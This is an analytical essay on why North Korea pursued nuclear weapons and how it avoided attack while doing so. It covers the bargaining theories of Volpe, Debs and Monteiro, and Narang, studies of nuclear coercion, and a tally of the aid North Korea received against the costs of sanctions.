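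### Did abandonment cause the bomb?

If abandonment was the cause, the programme should have sped up when the patrons withdrew and slowed when North Korea felt safer. Some evidence fits this pattern. North Korea threatened to build its own deterrent when Moscow was about to recognise South Korea, and it signed its safeguards agreement four months after President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons. Radchenko accepts that Kim had wanted nuclear weapons since the early 1960s, but argues that his intention to build them was "not solid and irreversible" in 1990.

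The longer record fits less well:

| Period | Support from Moscow and Beijing | Nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1985 | Both compete for Kim's loyalty | Builds the 5-megawatt reactor |
| 1986–1990 | Soviet arms deliveries reach their peak | Runs the reactor, builds a reprocessing plant |
| 1991–1994 | Subsidised trade ends; China recognises Seoul | Adds a second reprocessing line, unloads the reactor |
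| 1994–2002 | Russia lets its treaty lapse; China gives limited aid | Freezes plutonium production, secretly buys centrifuges |
| 2003–2017 | China keeps trading; both vote for sanctions | Tests six bombs |
| 2018–2026 | Both return as patrons | Grows from about 30 warheads in 2023 to 60 in 2026 |

The programme moved quickly in the late 1980s, when Soviet military aid was most generous, and again after 2023, when Russia and China were both supporting North Korea again. The longest halt in plutonium production came when their support was weakest. The view that North Korea sought the bomb because its patrons had abandoned it fits the years of testing better, but in those years Russia and China voted for sanctions after the tests.

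The abandonment explanation could still hold if North Korea's motive was fear of attack, whatever caused that fear. American assurances may have partly replaced a patron's protection after 1994. Kim also had reasons to feel unsafe well before 1990. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, notes that the United States sent nuclear-capable ships and aircraft into the Sea of Japan three times in response to North Korean provocations in the 1960s and 1970s. Volpe also dates Kim's decision to produce his own nuclear fuel and plutonium to the discovery that South Korea had a secret weapons programme. To the extent that these older fears drove North Korea's nuclear programme, the loss of Soviet and Chinese support explains less of it.

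If the programme was mainly a bargaining chip, we would expect North Korea to have kept it visible, stopped short of a weapon and accepted a good enough offer. It did roughly this in the early 1990s, when it offered to give up reprocessing and then froze its plants. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe finds this restraint puzzling. North Korea had lost Soviet protection, and it traded so little with the West that punishment for building a bomb would have done it little harm. Yet for about fifteen years it bargained over its ability to make weapons material instead of building an arsenal as fast as it could.

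Volpe gives two reasons for the delay in *The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy* (2017). The first is that Kim's government needed foreign money to keep the army and the political elite loyal after Soviet aid ended. The second is that talks protected Yongbyon from attack while work on missiles and enrichment continued elsewhere. Only the first reason supports the view that the programme was a bargaining chip, because a government that wanted the bomb all along would also have needed to protect Yongbyon. The secret centrifuges are hard to explain as a bargaining chip, since a government can't trade an asset the other side doesn't know about.

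If North Korea always intended to build the bomb, that would explain the centrifuges, the early questions about bomb-making and the arsenal of today. It would also mean that every agreement was a way to gain time. If so, Kim Jong Il gave up eight years of plutonium production and two large reactors under the freeze to gain that time. Written evidence of his father's plans may not exist. Volpe quotes Alexandre Mansourov, a scholar of the programme, who wrote that Kim Il Sung's nuclear intentions were "hidden away" in his head and never set out in any regulation.

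Some scholars explain the weapons program by domestic politics instead. Etel Solingen argues that rulers who depend on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons, while inward-looking rulers are freer to pursue them. North Korea, with its policy of self-reliance, is an obvious example of the second kind. But Debs and Monteiro object in *Nuclear Politics* (2016) that equally inward-looking governments in Egypt, Iraq and Libya never built a bomb. Self-reliance probably meant the Kims had less to lose by building the weapons, but it probably wasn't the reason they wanted them.

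The evidence best fits the view that the purpose of North Korea's nuclear programme changed over time. Kim Il Sung wanted the option of a bomb long before 1990, and he had most of what he needed to build one when he lost Soviet and Chinese support. That loss made the option more valuable to him, both for protection and as something to bargain with, because he had little else that other countries wanted. The collapse of the Agreed Framework then removed the restraint on plutonium production, and after the nuclear tests his successors had less and less reason to trade the programme away. The loss of support helps explain why North Korea was willing to negotiate over the programme in the early 1990s, but it explains much less about why the programme existed or why it is growing now.

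### How a weak state got away with it

A state that wants nuclear weapons has to avoid being attacked before it gets them. Debs and Monteiro count ten states that have built them and more than a dozen others that started military programmes and gave up. In their theory, a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing if the bomb's security benefits outweigh its cost, and it has an opportunity if its enemies would lose more by attacking than by letting it succeed. A weak state gains the most from a bomb but is usually the one its enemies can attack with the least loss.

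An ally can affect both conditions. A weaker state has little reason to build a bomb if its ally reliably protects everything it cares about. If it doubts its ally but its enemies still fear that ally, it has a reason to build one and some protection while it does. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a relatively weak state getting the bomb without a great-power protector, and they list North Korea among the "loose allies".

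This theory implies that if both patrons had abandoned North Korea completely, it would have wanted the bomb more but been less likely to get it. The danger, on this theory, came from North Korea losing Soviet support while keeping some of China's.

Vipin Narang of MIT comes to a similar conclusion by studying how states pursue the bomb. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) distinguishes four strategies: hedging, which means developing the ability to build a weapon without deciding to do so; sprinting openly towards one; hiding the work; and building it under the shelter of a major power. According to the Arms Control Association's review of Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, a major power shelters a client when the client is useful enough in other ways to outweigh worries about proliferation. The United States tolerated Israel's program in this way in the 1960s. In MIT's *A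 look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang said that North Korea could not have got nuclear weapons without China's shelter.

China kept North Korea supplied and softened the UN's response in 1993 and 1994, but North Korea's leverage did not depend entirely on China. The danger to Seoul did much to restrain Washington in 1994, and North Korea could have shelled the city without Chinese help. China voted for sanctions after every nuclear test, but it protected North Korea because it wanted a buffer, and that protection helped the weapons programme.

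The theory may also explain why Moscow's warnings of 1991 achieved so little. Debs and Monteiro find that a patron can stop a weak client from building a bomb by threatening to abandon it, as the United States did with Taiwan. The threat works because the client still has protection to lose. By the time Moscow pressed North Korea hard on inspections, it had already recognised South Korea and ended most of its subsidies to the North, so it had much less left to threaten to withdraw.

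### Bargaining with a bomb not yet built

Volpe argues that a state gets more from the prospect of a bomb than from the bomb itself. To extract concessions, it has to convince the other side that it can and will build a weapon if refused, and that it will stop if its demands are met. Progress toward a weapon makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. A government with a few grams of plutonium can freeze one plant and let inspectors watch it, while one with tested warheads would have to surrender them, open many more sites to inspection and overrule the officers and scientists whose careers depend on the weapons.

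In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Volpe places the best bargaining position at the point where a state first becomes able to make plutonium or enriched uranium for a weapon. His other examples include Japan, which used doubts about its nuclear future in the 1960s to press the United States to return Okinawa. *Proliferation Persuasion* sets out four possible results:

| | Weak promise to stop | Strong promise to stop |
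|---|---|---|
| Early stage of programme | Deadlock, as with North Korea for much of April 1993 to July 1994 | A deal on good terms, as with North Korea in October 1994 |
| Advanced stage of programme | Punishment, as with North Korea after its 2006 test | A deal at a high price to the challenger, as with Iran in November 2013 |

North Korea's two main deals broadly support this. In 1994, before it had tested a weapon, the country won a promise of two reactors and years of oil, but in 2007, after a test, it won a promise only of fuel. Washington had renewed its offer of oil four months after the test, however, so the test seems to have helped North Korea reopen negotiations, though on poorer terms.

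A larger problem with using the 1994 deal as an example is that North Korea was soon buying centrifuges in secret, though its promise had looked strong because inspectors could watch Yongbyon. Volpe's theory helps explain when Washington will make concessions in return for a promise, but not whether the other country will keep it.

A nuclear programme is also easiest to attack in its early stage. Iran bargained over its enrichment plants for more than twenty years without building a bomb, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the plants. North Korea took the same risk in 1994, but unlike most states in that position, it could threaten a major city, Seoul, in return.

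### Coercion before and after the bomb

North Korea was practised at this kind of bargaining long before it had plutonium. Narushige Michishita, a Japanese scholar of security policy, traces its use of force for diplomatic ends from 1966 to 2008 in *North Korea's Military-Diplomatic Campaigns* (2009). He argues that the campaigns were calculated and that their aims became more modest over the decades, ending with regime survival, economic aid and normal relations with the United States and Japan. In an early success, North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 and held its crew for eleven months, until an American general disowned a written apology and signed it.

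Michishita's history suggests that nuclear technology was not the only reason for North Korea's gains in the 1990s. Pyongyang already knew how to create a crisis and win concessions for ending it, and the plutonium programme let it create one that Washington could not ignore.

The main statistical study of nuclear coercion also lists the *Pueblo* as an American failure. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on the subject, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, which gives 242 pairs of challenger and target. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

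| | Challenger had nuclear weapons | Challenger had none |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors equal | 29% | 41% |
| The same estimate, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |

Only ten of the 49 nuclear-armed challengers in the 242 pairs succeeded. Once the model accounts for conventional strength, past conflict and what was at stake, the difference in success rates between nuclear and other challengers could be due to chance. The model therefore shows no advantage from nuclear weapons, but it does not show that they make threats less effective.

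Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the kind of demand. A nuclear weapon cannot seize a town intact or free a hostage. A coercing state that used one to punish a refusal would suffer enormous political damage, and its survival is rarely at stake. A state defending itself against destruction has much more to lose, so its nuclear threats are easier to believe.

Matthew Kroenig reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he compared 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, puts that side's chance of achieving its basic goals at more than ten times its opponent's. As the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023) summarises the reasoning, the weaker state would fare worse in a nuclear war and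 so has more reason to back down first.

Kroenig's evidence is weaker than it appears from those numbers. His 52 pairs come from only 20 crises, according to South Asian Voices, so many of them are not independent. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that Kroenig's result disappears under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and building the model.

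Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides have been misled by how states choose their crises. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can avoid a confrontation it expects to lose. The remaining crises tend to involve well-matched opponents, so arsenal size doesn't predict who wins. Nuclear weapons should matter more when a threat surprises the target, because the target had no chance to avoid the crisis. If they are right, some of the influence of nuclear weapons comes from keeping states out of confrontations, which can't be measured from a list of threats.

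The dispute between Kroenig and his critics has limited bearing on North Korea. Both datasets end in 2001, before North Korea had tested a bomb. Kroenig's argument implies that the United States, with thousands of warheads, should have the advantage over a country with about sixty. Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument implies that North Korea's warheads should help it resist demands but not win concessions. Neither argument gives Kim Jong Un much reason to expect American concessions, and he got none at Hanoi in 2019.

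The findings do not contradict Volpe either, since Sechser and Fuhrmann studied threats to use force, and North Korea's main threat in 1993 and 1994 was to go on making plutonium. It is less clear whether the findings apply to South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons of its own and is the intended target of the battlefield weapons Kim now wants. How far those weapons could coerce Seoul would depend largely on whether Kim believed the United States would retaliate.

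### What North Korea received

The Congressional Research Service put American aid to North Korea between 1995 and 2008 at more than $1.3 billion. Rather more than half was food, and about 40 percent was energy. The largest measurable amounts, including the $2.5 billion that KEDO received by 2005, are these:

| Donor | Period | Approximate amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1995–2008 | $1.3 billion, including $0.4 billion through KEDO | Food and fuel oil |
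| South Korea, through KEDO | 1995–2005 | $1.5 billion | Unfinished reactors |
| Japan, through KEDO | 1995–2005 | $0.5 billion | Unfinished reactors |
| European Union, through KEDO | 1995–2005 | $0.1 billion | Oil and reactors |
| South Korea's Hyundai group and government | 2000 | $0.5 billion | Secret payments around the first summit |

South Korea sent between 400,000 and 500,000 tons of grain in most years from 2000 to 2007, largely as loans that North Korea has not repaid. No reliable total exists for Chinese aid.

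Added together, these sums overstate what North Korea gained from its nuclear programme. KEDO spent most of its money on engineering and construction for reactors that never produced electricity. Donors sent food mainly because people were starving or because they feared a collapse, and the summit payments were part of Seoul's policy of reconciliation. The energy aid was most clearly tied to the nuclear deals, and the American share came to a little over half a billion dollars in fourteen years. Volpe calls the material benefits modest, which seems right.

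### What it cost

Sanctions cost North Korea far more than it received in aid. Its yearly exports fell by about $2.6 billion between 2016 and 2018. That drop is about as much as KEDO's members contributed in ten years, and roughly twice what the United States gave in fourteen. The true loss was smaller, because the country kept some of the coal and seafood it could not sell and smuggled out some of the rest. But the bans have now lasted nine years.

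Earlier, North Korea lost an important customer when Japan banned its goods, and more than $100 million a year in wages when South Korea closed the Kaesong industrial zone. Nobody can say how much foreign investment North Korea might have attracted without the weapons, though its treatment of creditors and investors would have kept many away anyway.

North Korea does not publish the cost of its nuclear weapons. US State Department estimates put its total military spending at more than a fifth of the economy, one of the highest shares in the world, but the nuclear portion is unknown. The country has kept an army of more than a million, although a small nuclear arsenal could in principle save money by replacing conventional forces.

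The weapons have not brought the diplomatic recognition that Kim Il Sung hoped for. Britain, Germany, Canada and several other Western countries opened relations with North Korea in 2000 and 2001, while its plutonium programme was frozen. The United States and Japan still have no diplomatic relations with it. Kim Jong Un met a sitting American president three times, which neither his father nor his grandfather had done, but the meetings led to no change in American laws or sanctions.

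### Deterrence and who benefits

North Korea's rulers most want the weapons to protect them from attack, but this gain is the hardest to measure. No one has invaded the country since 1953. For the first 53 years it had no tested bomb, so either its artillery and its treaty with China were enough to deter an attack, or its enemies did not want a war. Since the first nuclear test in 2006, the bomb has existed alongside these other factors, so there is no way to tell how much protection it adds.

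North Korean officials point to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Rebels backed by NATO air power overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011. The comparison is looser than the officials suggest, because Libya was years away from a weapon, had no great-power ally and had no neighbouring capital within range of its guns. Even so, Kim Jong Un would understandably not want to risk the same fate by disarming.

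For him, even a small reduction in the risk of war could justify a very large cost, because losing a war would probably mean losing his life. Other North Koreans would also suffer terribly in a war, so they benefit too if the weapons prevent one. But they bear most of the cost of the sanctions and the military budget, and they have no say in the decision. The arsenal may well have benefited the Kim family while leaving nearly everyone else in the country worse off.
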